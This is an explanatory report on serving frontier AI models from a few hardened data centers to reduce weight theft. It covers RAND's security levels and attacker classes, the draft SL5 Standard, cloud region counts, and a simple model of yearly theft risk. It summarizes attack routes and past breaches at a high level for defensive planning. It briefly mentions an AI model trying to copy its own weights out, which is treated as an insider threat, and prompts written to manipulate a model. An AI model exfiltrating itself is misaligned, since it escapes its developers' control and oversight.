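# Serving Frontier AI Models from a Few Hardened Data Centers

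## How frontier models are served, and where the weights sit

Serving frontier AI models from a few hardened data centers is a proposed way to make the most capable models harder to steal. A frontier model is one that matches or beats the most capable models of its time. Training a model produces its weights, a very large file of numbers that encodes what the model can do. Anyone who has that file can run the model without its developer. Companies currently run their strongest models from many data centers, often in several countries, and each data center needs a copy of the weights. Under the proposal, a company would keep the weights of its most capable models at a few sites built to resist theft by criminals and state intelligence services. Everyone else would use the models over the network, perhaps with more delay, higher prices or tighter access rules.

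Inference, or serving, means running a trained model to answer requests. A serving site is one data center, inside one physical boundary, that serves a given model. A model's fleet is all of its serving sites.

### The path of one request

Suppose an engineer in Milan asks Claude Fable 5.1, a model from the American company Anthropic, to find a bug in a program. Her employer buys access to the model through Bedrock, a cloud service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that resells models from several developers.

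Her question goes first to AWS's Milan Region (AWS's term for a cluster of data centers in one area), but another Region may process it. *Introducing cross-Region inference for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock*, which AWS wrote with OpenAI, describes how this works for a different set of models. The customer calls a source Region, and AWS forwards the request to a destination Region with free computing capacity. AWS's log of the call records which Region processed it.

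*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides an AI data center into access, computing, storage and management zones. When the request arrives, a gateway in the access zone counts the customer's usage, enforces rate limits, can filter content, and sends the request to suitable servers in the computing zone.

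Those servers contain accelerators, chips that specialize in the arithmetic of neural networks. Each accelerator has its own high-bandwidth memory in the same package as the processor. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so engineers split the weights across many accelerators connected by very fast links. A complete copy of the weights loaded across such a group is called a replica. Each replica processes many users' requests at once.

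The software turns the engineer's question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (about four tokens to every three words). The replica then computes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the accelerators use the weights again, along with a cache of intermediate results from the conversation so far. The weights therefore have to stay in memory right beside the processors for as long as the replica is in service, because fetching them from distant storage for each request would be far too slow. The answer's tokens go back through the gateway, where further filters may check them, and then to Milan. Only text, usually kilobytes of it, moves in and out during this process, while the weights stay in place.

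The operator sends the weights file to the site's storage zone, and the servers load it from there into memory. The file normally stays in storage afterward, because replicas fail and need reloading. At the scale of the newest facilities, Guo and Tomlinson write, hardware breaks down daily and sometimes hourly.

### Why a theft is lasting

If a thief copies the weights, the developer still has its own copy and may notice nothing. It also has no way to delete the thief's copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND that later AI security standards have built on, compares what it takes to make a model with what it takes to use a stolen one. A rival making equivalent weights needs the data, the methods and the computing power, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has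 the file needs enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens at 2024 prices, and knowledge of the model's architecture (the way its parts fit together), which a thief might be able to infer from the file.

RAND counted one definite case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. RAND observed that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. If someone steals a model from one site and publishes it, security at every other site, however good, therefore no longer protects that model.

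If the weights were stolen, the developer would also lose its safeguards, some of which are not in the weights at all. When AWS (2026) announced Claude Fable 5 in June, it described a second product, Claude Mythos 5, as the same model without the safety classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor traffic and block dangerous requests. *Claude Fable 5.1*, AWS's documentation page for the newer model, describes classifiers that block certain requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences. A thief who copied only the weights of such a model would not get its classifiers, or the account checks, usage logs and rate limits that are also part of the service around the model. Training also gives a model some tendency to refuse harmful requests. That tendency is stored in the weights, but whoever holds them can weaken it with further training.

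The loss of control over stolen weights lasts, but the thief's advantage over everyone else fades as newer models overtake the stolen one. A theft therefore matters most for a model that is well ahead of what anybody can download freely. The techniques and design know-how behind the models are also worth stealing, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with these. They are scattered across source code, documents and people's heads, and a spy could pick up some of them from a short conversation. Weights, by contrast, are a single digital object with a definite location, so a policy that limits locations can help protect them.

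### Copies, replicas and sites

A model that "is in thirty places" could have thirty copies in storage, thirty replicas in memory or thirty sites serving it. These counts change differently when a company concentrates its serving in fewer sites.

Every serving site normally stores at least one copy of the weights as files on disk, and there may be other copies in backups or on research machines. RAND listed five settings in which developers need to protect weights: training, research, the company's internal use, the public service, and installations that another organization runs on its own premises. A forgotten copy on a research cluster can let an attacker get the weights without breaching a serving site, and RAND made the same point about less secure copies in general.

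The replicas and the sites are easiest to see in an example. All of its numbers are illustrative. Take a model with one trillion parameters (individual weights) and one byte for each, which makes a file of 1 terabyte (TB). RAND wrote in 2024 that frontier models already took up terabytes and would grow, so 1 TB is on the modest side. Suppose that one replica fills one rack, a cabinet of servers, and that the rack draws 130 kilowatts (kW). A site that can feed 100 megawatts (MW) to its racks then holds

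100,000 kW ÷ 130 kW ≈ 770 replicas.

The power per rack is an assumption. At 200 kW per rack, the same site would hold 500 replicas. At the original power per rack, it would hold about 615 if a fifth of the 100 MW went to cooling and other equipment. If the model needed two racks per replica, the count would halve.

Suppose that users send enough requests to keep 7,700 replicas busy. The company could put 77 replicas in each of a hundred 10 MW sites, 770 in each of ten 100 MW sites, or all of them in a single 1,000 MW site. In each arrangement the chips hold about 7,700 TB of weights in total, because demand determines the number of replicas. Using fewer sites does reduce the number of stored weight files, if each site keeps one or two.

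Concentrating replicas in fewer sites can achieve only so much by itself, because a thief needs to copy the 1 TB of weights only once, and any of the 7,700 replicas contains them. Using ten sites instead of a hundred leaves fewer fences to guard, fewer local workforces to vet and more money to spend on each site. But a hundred-megawatt site also has ten times as many racks as a ten-megawatt one, with more technicians and more deliveries of spare parts.

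### Where the strongest models run in late 2026

Developers sell their models through their own apps and programming interfaces and through the large clouds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra became generally available on Bedrock on 8 September, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). AWS offers Claude Fable 5.1 through both Bedrock and a separate Claude Platform on AWS (AWS, 2026). Microsoft and Google also resell other companies' frontier models, so a count from one cloud gives a lower limit for the whole fleet.

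AWS publishes the most useful detail. Customers can call Claude Fable 5.1 from 35 Regions, of which 33 are commercial, from Stockholm to Cape Town, and two serve the US government. But AWS names only seven Regions where the model processes requests. Six are commercial Regions in the United States and Canada, and the seventh is one of the two government Regions. The total could be higher, because the engineer in Milan can use only the "global" option, under which AWS may send her request to any commercial Region that runs the model, and the model's page does not list those Regions.

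GPT-6 Astra was less widely available when it arrived on Bedrock. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 17 Regions from which customers could call the model, but only Oregon could handle a request entirely within the Region. Customers in the United States and central Canada could keep their requests inside a US group of Regions. Those in Europe, Asia and Brazil could use only the global option.

Customers can also call Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, from 35 Regions. AWS's *Claude Opus 5* lists far more processing locations for this model, including eight in Europe, two in Australia and two in India. Claude Mythos 5, the version without the classifiers, is available only to selected customers, and AWS's *Claude Mythos 5* lists a single Region for it, Northern Virginia.

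| Model on Amazon Bedrock | Regions customers can call from | Regions AWS names as places of processing (minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 35 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 35 | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra (at its September launch) | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 (restricted) | 1 | 1 |

A Region usually contains several data centers, so it can contain more than one serving site. Regions are far apart, so each one that processes requests must have at least one site. On AWS alone, Claude Opus 5 therefore has at least 20 sites and Claude Fable 5.1 at least seven. The true numbers are probably higher, but the companies do not publish them.

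The more sensitive of the three Claude models are served from fewer locations, but security may not be the reason. AWS says it limits who may use Mythos 5 because of the risk of misuse, but does not say why it keeps the model in one Region. A small customer base, which needs few replicas, or a shortage of the newest chips could also explain the pattern. Nothing in AWS's documentation suggests that the Virginia facility is any harder to break into than the others.

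The arrangement shows that customers can already call a model from their own Region without the weights being there. AWS even gives customers a reason not to restrict location, since it prices global routing for OpenAI's models below the options that keep a request within one Region or geography (*Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing*, 2026). For GPT-6 Astra, AWS charges $10 per million input tokens on the global option and $11 on the others. Some customers pay the extra dollar because laws or contracts require their data to stay in a particular place.

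### Five security levels and five classes of attacker

How well a site should be protected against theft depends on who might attempt it. The field now uses two scales from RAND's 2024 report, one ranking attackers from OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity") and the other ranking protection from SL1 to SL5 (for "security level"). A system is at a given security level if it can stop attackers at the OC level with the same number.

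| Security level | What the system can do | Attacker class | Examples of the attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely thwart amateur attempts | OC1 | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts | OC2 | Professional individual hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Likely thwart cybercrime syndicates and insiders | OC3 | Famous criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
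| SL4 | Likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | OC4 | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by the top institutions | OC5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest |

The classes describe operations, not organizations. One intelligence service may run more than a hundred OC4 operations in a year and reserve OC5 operations for a few targets. RAND also scored how feasible each of 38 attack methods is for each class. It says a system at SL4 will "likely" stop its attackers, but for SL5 it requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system would do so.

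RAND interviewed 32 experts, who largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more and more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against anyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND offered its lists of measures as guidance, not as a standard to certify against. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* takes its definition of SL5 from RAND's report and turns it into a first set of requirements for AI data centers.

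RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and serving models was a large part of the difficulty. Its SL5 measures would keep stored weights on a network with no outside connection, but RAND made an exception for weights in production use, because a model that serves the public needs some outside connection. It called for more research on how to run a model as a live service and still meet SL5.

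## What the proposals would limit

A developer that wants fewer places to guard could limit the weight files it stores, the systems that can read them, the buildings that house those systems, or the network links between the buildings. The published proposals differ in which of these they restrict, and none sets a maximum number of sites.

Four documents matter most. RAND's 2024 report has rules for copies of model weights at each security level above the lowest. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* confines weights to isolated networks, each inside one facility. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the American think tank Institute for Progress, Nevo asks the US government to build secure sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which covers how countries could check that others are keeping an AI treaty, comes closest to capping the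 number of sites.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Number of sites |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Which systems may hold the weights, and who may make new copies | No figure; a "small number" of storage locations from SL3 |
| *SL5 Standard for AI Security* | Each Weight Enclave to one facility, with no direct network links between enclaves | No figure; several allowed |
| Nevo | Nothing by itself; it would create secure sites for later use | No figure; small pilots, then full-scale facilities |
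| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | The physical places where a model's weights may be | The training data center and "maybe a few other data centers" |

### Copies and the systems that hold them

RAND recommends centralization starting at SL2. A developer at this level should gather every copy of the weights onto a limited number of systems where it controls and monitors access. RAND calls this a prerequisite for many other protections. For example, a security team cannot log access to a copy it does not know about.

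The detailed SL2 measures keep weights on servers and off laptops. The company must either block people from making stray copies or search its network for them regularly. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers at AI companies still sometimes had weights on their laptops. She guessed, without public figures, that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3.

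The systems RAND had in mind are servers, which can be in any number of data centers. For physical security at SL2, RAND accepts the large cloud companies' ordinary data centers.

At SL3, a company may store weights only in a small number of centrally managed locations. RAND's examples are separate copies for training, research and production, so "location" seems to mean a place in the company's computer systems, not a geographic site. Employees cannot make further copies on their own. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each new copy, whether it is for a new data center or to duplicate the production model.

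RAND recommends that at most 20 people be able to copy the weights, at most 50 have direct access to them on an isolated network, and at most 100 be able to run their own code on them through an interface that limits the output. It sets no maximum number of data centers, and an executive could approve a thirtieth data center by the same procedure as a second. SL3 therefore prevents the uncontrolled spread of copies but still lets a company expand to more data centers.

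Another SL3 measure might rule out more sites. It recommends that a developer keeping weights with a cloud provider use a network reserved for sensitive data, and RAND's example is AWS GovCloud rather than standard AWS. AWS offers Claude Fable 5.1 in only two government Regions, so a developer that took the example literally would have few cloud locations left unless the provider built similar networks elsewhere.

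At SL4, weights may be kept only in what RAND calls protected setups, which are physically separate from everything around them and communicate through a few defined connections. A setup can be a single machine or a whole data center, and a model may have several, each with its own copy of the weights. RAND doubted that standard cloud services could provide such setups, though it thought a more customized service might. SL4 does not cap the number of sites, but every setup needs guards on all access routes at all times, special hardware at its connections and a log of everyone who enters. The cost would encourage a company to have few sites.

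For SL5, RAND proposed developing a tamper-resistant device that would hold the weights, run the model and have no way to output the weights. It would be an AI version of a hardware security module, which uses a cryptographic key internally and does not release it. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, have a similar problem because they must constantly use extremely sensitive keys, and these modules can protect such keys. RAND expected a public service to need many copies of the device. Each copy would carry its own protection, which could weaken the case for concentrating them in a few buildings, although RAND still wanted every device inside a setup that met the SL4 rules. In 2024 it knew of no working example, and it left open whether one device should be able to pass its weights to another when demand rose.

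Isolation also conflicts with what customers want from a commercial service. RAND warned that most uses of frontier models require them to be online nearly all the time, which limits how far a company can isolate them. Its SL5 measures put security ahead of availability. Staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network to diagnose a failed production system, even if the service stays down. RAND excluded protection against outages from its report, so it did not work out how many sites a reliable service would need.

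### One facility for each enclave

The siting rule in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* comes from the SL5 Task Force, a project that began in March 2025 inside the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit. Lisa Thiergart, who gave the 2025 talk, leads the task force with Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group describes its mission as giving American AI companies the option to activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to. It wants that option to exist by 2028 or 2029.

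The Standard is still a preliminary draft, version 0.1, published in March 2026. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips, and takes the form of additions to a catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Companies are not required to adopt it. The acknowledgments list senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, with a caveat that those listed do not necessarily endorse the whole document.

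The draft is designed for an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, and who spend years on it with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. It also treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, though version 0.1 has no measures specifically against this. The strictest rules protect "covered models", those past a capability threshold that the developer sets.

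The Standard describes an SL5 Network that connects offices, research machines and data centers over encrypted links, even when they are far apart. Inside this network are Weight Enclaves, which hold the weights of covered models and every system that must read them for training, serving or research. Each enclave must lie within a single facility. A company can have enclaves at several facilities but may not connect them directly by network. Each enclave has an outflow limit, a physical cap on how much data can leave it, and any transfer that exceeds the limit must go by encrypted physical media.

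This arrangement lets staff work at a distance from the weights. Thiergart argued in 2025 that putting data centers and engineers in the same place would be extremely hard because none of the engineers wanted to move to the desert. The Standard gives San Francisco as an example of a remote office on the outer network.

The drafters are less sure about the links between enclaves. They ask whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row, and invite evidence that could change the requirement. If no one can, they concede that training one model across several sites may prove infeasible under their rule, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates that can be as large as the weights. They offer one speculative alternative, a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which the sites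 exchange updates once a day on physical media.

The proposals would limit serving much less than training, because a site that only runs a finished model needs the weights once per version. As an illustration, sending six versions a year to ten sites would take 60 courier deliveries a year. After each delivery, the sites could answer requests independently of one another. Urgent corrections to the weights would also have to wait for a courier, but this drawback is small compared with the daily traffic that training would need.

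### Why the Standard does not fit a public service

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* was written for a company close to automating its own AI research. It argues that, at that stage, more of a frontier model's value comes from research inside the company than from customers. It cites OpenAI's announcement that the company expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

The network rules follow from that choice. The SL5 Network would be allowed no outside connections. The government's catalog covers how an organization separates its publicly accessible components from the rest, but this network would have no such components. An employee in a protected office could query a covered model, but the engineer in Milan could not, because no network path would connect her to the enclave.

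A developer could follow the Standard and keep its customers by reserving its covered models for its own staff and selling access to weaker ones. Because the developer sets the threshold, it could also choose one high enough that the siting rule applied to none of its commercial models.

A public service could also use the enclave without the closed outer network. Under the Standard, the enclave's boundary is already meant to let requests in and answers out while the weights stay inside. The service would also need a tightly controlled connection between that boundary and the internet. It could keep the one-facility rule and the ban on direct links between enclaves unchanged. But it would not comply with the Standard as drafted, and the connection would give attackers a route that the Standard deliberately removes.

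The draft's screening rule could also delay replies to customers. All data from outside would wait in a separate staging area until automated screening cleared it, and people would review at least a sample of what the screening flagged. The rule covers prompts as well as training data, because an attacker can write text that manipulates a model. Training data can wait, but paying customers expect replies to begin within seconds. The draft also acknowledges that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

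One of the open problems Thiergart listed in 2025 was whether inference could continue at all at SL5 or whether everything would be closed. RAND's 2026 design for a secure inference data center, an SL5 site that only runs trained models, is one attempt at an answer.

### Sites built for the purpose

Nevo, a co-author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes that the US Department of Defense or Department of Energy first pay for small pilot facilities that can run models but cannot do the large initial training. Staff would use the pilots to test security technology, learn how to operate it, and run sensitive work for government clients. Full-scale SL5 facilities would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories. Nevo judged that no existing facility could both make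 full use of frontier models and defend them against the strongest states.

The pilots would also be used in emergencies to secure a model whose importance becomes clear only after training. This is a sensible use for a few secure sites, but moving a model there helps only if nobody has already stolen a copy and the developer can find and delete every earlier one, which requires keeping track of copies beforehand.

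Nevo does not propose to ban serving models from other sites. Like the SL5 Task Force, Nevo wants to create an option that the government could later require or reward, and that companies could also adopt voluntarily. Nevo stresses that having the option does not by itself slow AI development. That makes the plan easier to accept, but until the secure sites become mandatory, companies could also keep the same weights in ordinary data centers. Nevo's own account of the market suggests that companies would not give up those data centers unprompted, because they bear only part of the harm from a compromised model, and a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that do not.

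*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would limit sites for a different reason. To monitor how a model is used, an inspector has to watch every running copy of it. The paper therefore suggests containing the weights, during both training and deployment, in the data center where the developer trained the model and perhaps a few others. This is the only one of the four proposals that directly limits physical sites, and it gives the limit only as "a small number".

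For a limit to serve this purpose, another party to the agreement must be able to verify that the security is good enough, including against insiders. A foreign government would have to be convinced that the developer's own staff could not smuggle out a copy of the model. The paper cites RAND's judgment that security against the most capable states could take many years to achieve, and concludes that work should start early.

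### What the developers have published

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets goals that the company can revise, though it promises to try not to weaken a goal merely because it could not meet it. In an update dated 19 October 2026, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centers. It said this security matters more as it builds its own data centers and increases its "bare-metal" deployments, in which a company runs its software directly on whole servers without a cloud provider's usual layer in between. This suggests that Anthropic expects to have more sites to protect, and it could meet such goals while adding them.

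The public version of the Roadmap omits some details, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about current protections. All full-time employees see the full version, as do the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. The company might well keep a limit on sites private too, so outsiders cannot conclude much from the lack of a published number.

Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether the outputs of its live service come from a particular set of weights. This protects customers and the company against someone tampering with or replacing the model. It does not show where copies of the weights are, so it would not reveal a stolen copy running on somebody else's machines. The Roadmap describes plans like these. Risk Reports, the first of which Anthropic published under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, assess how much catastrophic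 risk its models pose given existing protections.

VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports that in October 2023 OpenAI said it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models outside OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, and that others could use its most capable models only through an interface. This policy limited which organizations could have the weights, but left Microsoft free to run the models in any number of its data centers. The group of organizations has since grown, because AWS now processes requests to GPT-6 Astra in its own Regions.

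The clearest public commitment Nevo found from Google DeepMind was in version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from 2025, which planned SL2 security for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. Nevo thought this far too weak because SL2 does not protect against criminal syndicates or insiders. Nevo also criticized OpenAI's framework of the same year for committing to no concrete security measures at a comparable threshold. Either company may have tightened its plans since. If Google DeepMind followed RAND's measures for SL2, it would have to track copies of the model and keep them on monitored servers, but it could still serve the model from any number of ordinary cloud data centers.

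## How the number of sites changes the chance of theft

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so each additional serving site raises the chance of theft by methods that depend on access to a particular site, such as bribing a technician there. Other methods work about as well against three sites as against thirty. For example, if the software that loads the model has the same flaw everywhere, an attacker who knows the flaw can use it at any site. How much a company reduces its risk by closing sites therefore depends on which kind of method is the bigger threat.

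### Routes that multiply with sites

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* groups its 38 routes to the weights by technique, such as running unauthorized code or recruiting insiders. The table below instead sorts them by whether they multiply with the number of sites. This sorting is our own, and a security engineer could reasonably move some rows.

The scores in the table are RAND's estimates, on a scale of 1 to 5, of how likely a single operation by an attacker of a given class is to succeed. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and a score of 5 means more than 80%.

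| Route to the weights | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Does it multiply with sites? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less secure extra copies | 3 | 5 | 5 | Yes, for copies kept at serving sites |
| Errors in configuration or security policy | 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes, unless one template sets up every site |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 2 | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Direct physical access to machines | 3 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Defeating electronic locks, cameras and alarms | 1 | 3 | 5 | Yes |
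| Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Bribing or recruiting staff | 4 | 4 | 5 | Yes for local technicians, no for headquarters staff |
| Planting a job candidate | 1 | 3 | 5 | Yes for local technicians, no for headquarters staff |
| Tricking staff into giving access (social engineering) | 5 | 5 | 5 | Mostly no |
| Credentials left exposed | 4 | 5 | 5 | Mostly no |
| Flaws in machine-learning software | 4 | 4 | 5 | No |
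| Suppliers' services and equipment | 4 | 5 | 5 | Mostly no |
| Outside code in the company's own software | 4 | 5 | 5 | No |

Of the theft routes that grow in number as sites are added, extra copies of the weights have the highest score for OC4, the ordinary operations of capable states. Closing a site removes all of its copies at once, on disk and in memory, but it doesn't remove a forgotten copy on a research cluster elsewhere.

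Nine of the 38 routes score 5 for OC4, and only one of them, extra copies, clearly multiplies with the number of sites. The other eight involve software flaws, stolen or misused credentials, deceived employees and compromised suppliers. A state attacker therefore has several good options against an ordinary company that do not depend on how many data centers the company runs.

Physical routes become much more feasible at OC5, the top-priority operations of the strongest states. From OC4 to OC5, the feasibility score rises from 3 to 5 for defeating electronic locks and cameras, from 2 to 4 for an armed break-in, and from 3 to 5 for planting a job candidate. A company defending only against OC4 could focus on software and credentials first, but one defending against OC5 also has to protect each building, so the number of buildings matters more to it.

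### How far to trust the scores

RAND asked its experts to imagine an average technology company with SL1 protections, the ordinary security that anyone can buy. Frontier developers should be harder targets, since Thiergart guessed in 2025 that most were between SL2 and SL3. RAND also counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if finishing the theft required other routes. A score of 5 for extra copies is therefore very different from an 80% chance that a developer loses its model.

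However, each score is for one operation, and RAND noted that the chance of at least one success rises when many attempts are likely. A leading state can run a hundred or more OC4 operations in a year. If, for example, ten of them targeted one developer and each had a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 18%.

The numbers are rough averages of expert opinion. RAND's experts mostly agreed about software flaws, credentials, extra copies and configuration errors. They disagreed widely about physical access, wiretaps, suppliers and recruited staff, so most of the risks that multiply with the number of sites are also among the least certain. They did agree that insiders are a significant source of risk.

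RAND does not appear to have published revised scores for weights since 2024. Its 2026 report on algorithmic insights, the techniques behind the models, uses the same attacker classes, and RAND describes it as an extension of the earlier framework. Participants in the 2026 study rated human intelligence methods as highly feasible for every class of attacker, down to amateurs. In 2024, RAND gave the two least capable classes, OC1 and OC2, the lowest possible score on all five of its methods for getting weights through people. The two results are compatible because techniques, unlike weights, can leak in conversation.

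The scores for weak attackers may also be out of date because AI agents have become better at hacking. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with humans at offensive hacking and argues that the simpler test settings are now too easy for the agents. RAND had already marked seven routes, including social engineering and all five that are specific to AI, as likely to change very rapidly. Closing sites would leave nearly all seven in place.

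### Breaches of each kind

The public record has examples of both kinds of route, though few involve model weights. RAND collected many, up to the middle of 2024.

Extra copies of data led to a breach at Uber, where attackers found backups of user data in a less secure environment outside the live service. Configuration errors can also expose far more data than the illustrative 1 TB weight file from the first section. In 2023, Microsoft accidentally made 38 TB of confidential data public, including passwords and backups of employees' workstations, because an access token for its Azure cloud gave access to more data than intended.

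Attackers also enter sites in person. At the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, attackers posing as overnight janitors installed keystroke recorders on computers to try to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. In Chicago, robbers broke into a data facility, incapacitated the guard and stole server equipment worth thousands of dollars. It was the site's fourth break-in in two years. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the army sent soldiers into data centers across the country and held at gunpoint any employees who resisted. Companies with no data center in Myanmar were not exposed to this.

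Breaches that exploit a shared weakness tend to reach many victims at once. In the SolarWinds attack, hackers compromised one software supplier and through it affected Microsoft, Intel, Cisco, the Pentagon and the US government's cybersecurity agency. In the Storm-0558 attack, the intruders obtained a single cryptographic key, forged login tokens with it and got into the email accounts of dozens of organizations. Neither attack required physical access to a data center.

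AI software has had the same problem, and a company that installs the same vulnerable software at every site is exposed at all of them. Many leading AI companies use a framework called Ray to spread work across machines, and flaws in it let attackers compromise models, reach sensitive data and steal computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Another attacker slipped a malicious package into prerelease versions of PyTorch, one of the most common toolkits for building models, and the package extracted data from the systems that installed it.

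Attackers often steal credentials from computers outside the data center. In the breach of the password manager LastPass, they exploited a flaw in an outdated media program on an employee's home computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. The attackers recorded the employee's password and used it to reach the company's sensitive material.

The most ambitious operations combine both kinds of cause. Stuxnet sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. According to press reports that RAND cites, its planners set up several front companies and attacked five vendors to get one mechanic into the building with a USB drive. Natanz was a single, heavily protected site on an isolated network, but the attackers got in through its suppliers.

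None of this gives a rate of theft. When RAND looked for successful attacks, many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of never became public. Companies also keep some breaches quiet. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had acted alone. The closest thing to a frequency is RAND's summary of more than 20,000 breaches in US government records. More than 11% involved an organization disclosing its own data by accident, and almost 12% had some physical element. Those breaches were mostly not thefts by intelligence services, so they are weak evidence of how an intelligence service would try to steal a frontier model.

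### A simple model of the yearly risk

A formula makes the difference between the two kinds of cause easier to see. Let p be the chance that, in a given year, someone steals the weights through a weakness that belongs to one particular site. Let q be the chance that someone steals them through a shared cause, and let S be the number of sites. The company keeps its weights for the year only if no shared cause succeeds, which has probability 1 − q, and every one of the S sites holds, which has probability (1 − p)^S. The chance of a theft is what remains:

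P = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)^S

Nobody knows p or q for a real company, so all the values here are illustrative. The real values cannot be taken from RAND's scores, which measure single steps against a weaker target. Twenty sites is realistic, since AWS alone serves Claude Opus 5 from at least twenty.

| Number of sites | p = 2%, q = 0 | p = 2%, q = 10% | p = 0.5%, q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 12% | 10% |
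| 3 | 6% | 15% | 11% |
| 10 | 18% | 26% | 14% |
| 20 | 33% | 40% | 19% |

If the sites share no causes of theft, going from 20 sites to three cuts the yearly risk from 33% to 6%. With a shared risk of 10%, the same change cuts it from 40% to 15%. The reduction is still about 25 percentage points, but most of the remaining 15% is shared risk, which closing more sites can't reduce. Even a single site with almost no risk of its own would have a 10% risk.

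When the risks are small, the chance of theft P is roughly q + S × p, where q is the risk shared by all sites, S is the number of sites, and p is the risk at each site. With three sites at 2% each and a shared risk of 10%, this gives 16%, while the exact formula gives about 15%.

Hardening three sites until p falls from 2% to 0.5% lowers the total chance of theft only from 15% to 11%. Halving q to 5% while keeping p at 2% gives just under 11%, so at this point money may do more good spent on software review and supplier vetting than on hardening the sites. Hardening all 20 sites to 0.5% gives 19%, not far from the 15% for three sites at 2%. A company that could afford to harden 20 sites would get most of the benefit of concentration without closing any, but it would have to pay for guards, special hardware and staff vetting at all 20.

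The argument depends most on the value of q. At q = 50%, which is not absurd for a company with SL2 protections facing a determined state, serving from a few sites lowers the risk of theft from 67% to 53%. A company seems unlikely to accept slower service and a large construction bill for that reduction.

Concentration could also lower q, but only if a company isolates its sites, which is more affordable when there are few of them. It might run a small, closely reviewed set of programs on a few purpose-built sites and cut them off from its office network, so that a password stolen from a researcher's home computer would not give access to them. The Weight Enclaves in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* are an attempt at this.

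### When sites differ and attackers choose

The formula gives every site the same p, but in real fleets the risk varies from site to site. Suppose 19 sites have a 1% risk each and the last, a leased hall with a careless operator, has 20%. With no shared causes, the chance of theft from at least one site is 34%, almost the same as for 20 sites at 2%. Closing only the careless site lowers the risk to 17%, while closing 17 of the good sites instead leaves three sites and a risk of 22%.

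A fleet of three sites can have a higher chance of theft than a fleet of 19. A rule that limits only the number of sites would reward the company even for closing its more secure ones, so it would need to be paired with a minimum security standard for each site.

Intelligence services look for poorly secured sites. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk on how states steal well-guarded secrets, gives the F-35 fighter as an example. Many companies worked on the aircraft, and Chinese attackers broke into some of the less secure ones, then used that access to get into others. If a network connects the sites in a fleet, an intruder at the weakest one could move on to the rest in the same way. The *SL5 Standard*'s ban on direct links between enclaves would close that path.

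The formula also assumes that each site has an independent chance of theft every year, which may not hold when attackers choose their target. Suppose instead that one state wants the weights, has one good method, and picks one site to use it on. If all the sites are equally strong, the risk is 2% whether there are three sites or 20. The real risk presumably lies between these cases. Several attackers may try, and each may try several sites, but a method that fails at one site will often fail at an identical one. RAND points out that states reuse the tools they have already built, which makes a second attack cheaper but also more like the first.

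With p = 2% and q = 10%, going from 20 equal sites to three lowers the chance of theft by about 25 percentage points if the sites' risks are fully independent, and not at all if either every site is breached or none is. The actual reduction lies between these two extremes and depends on how varied the sites and the attackers are, which outsiders cannot observe.

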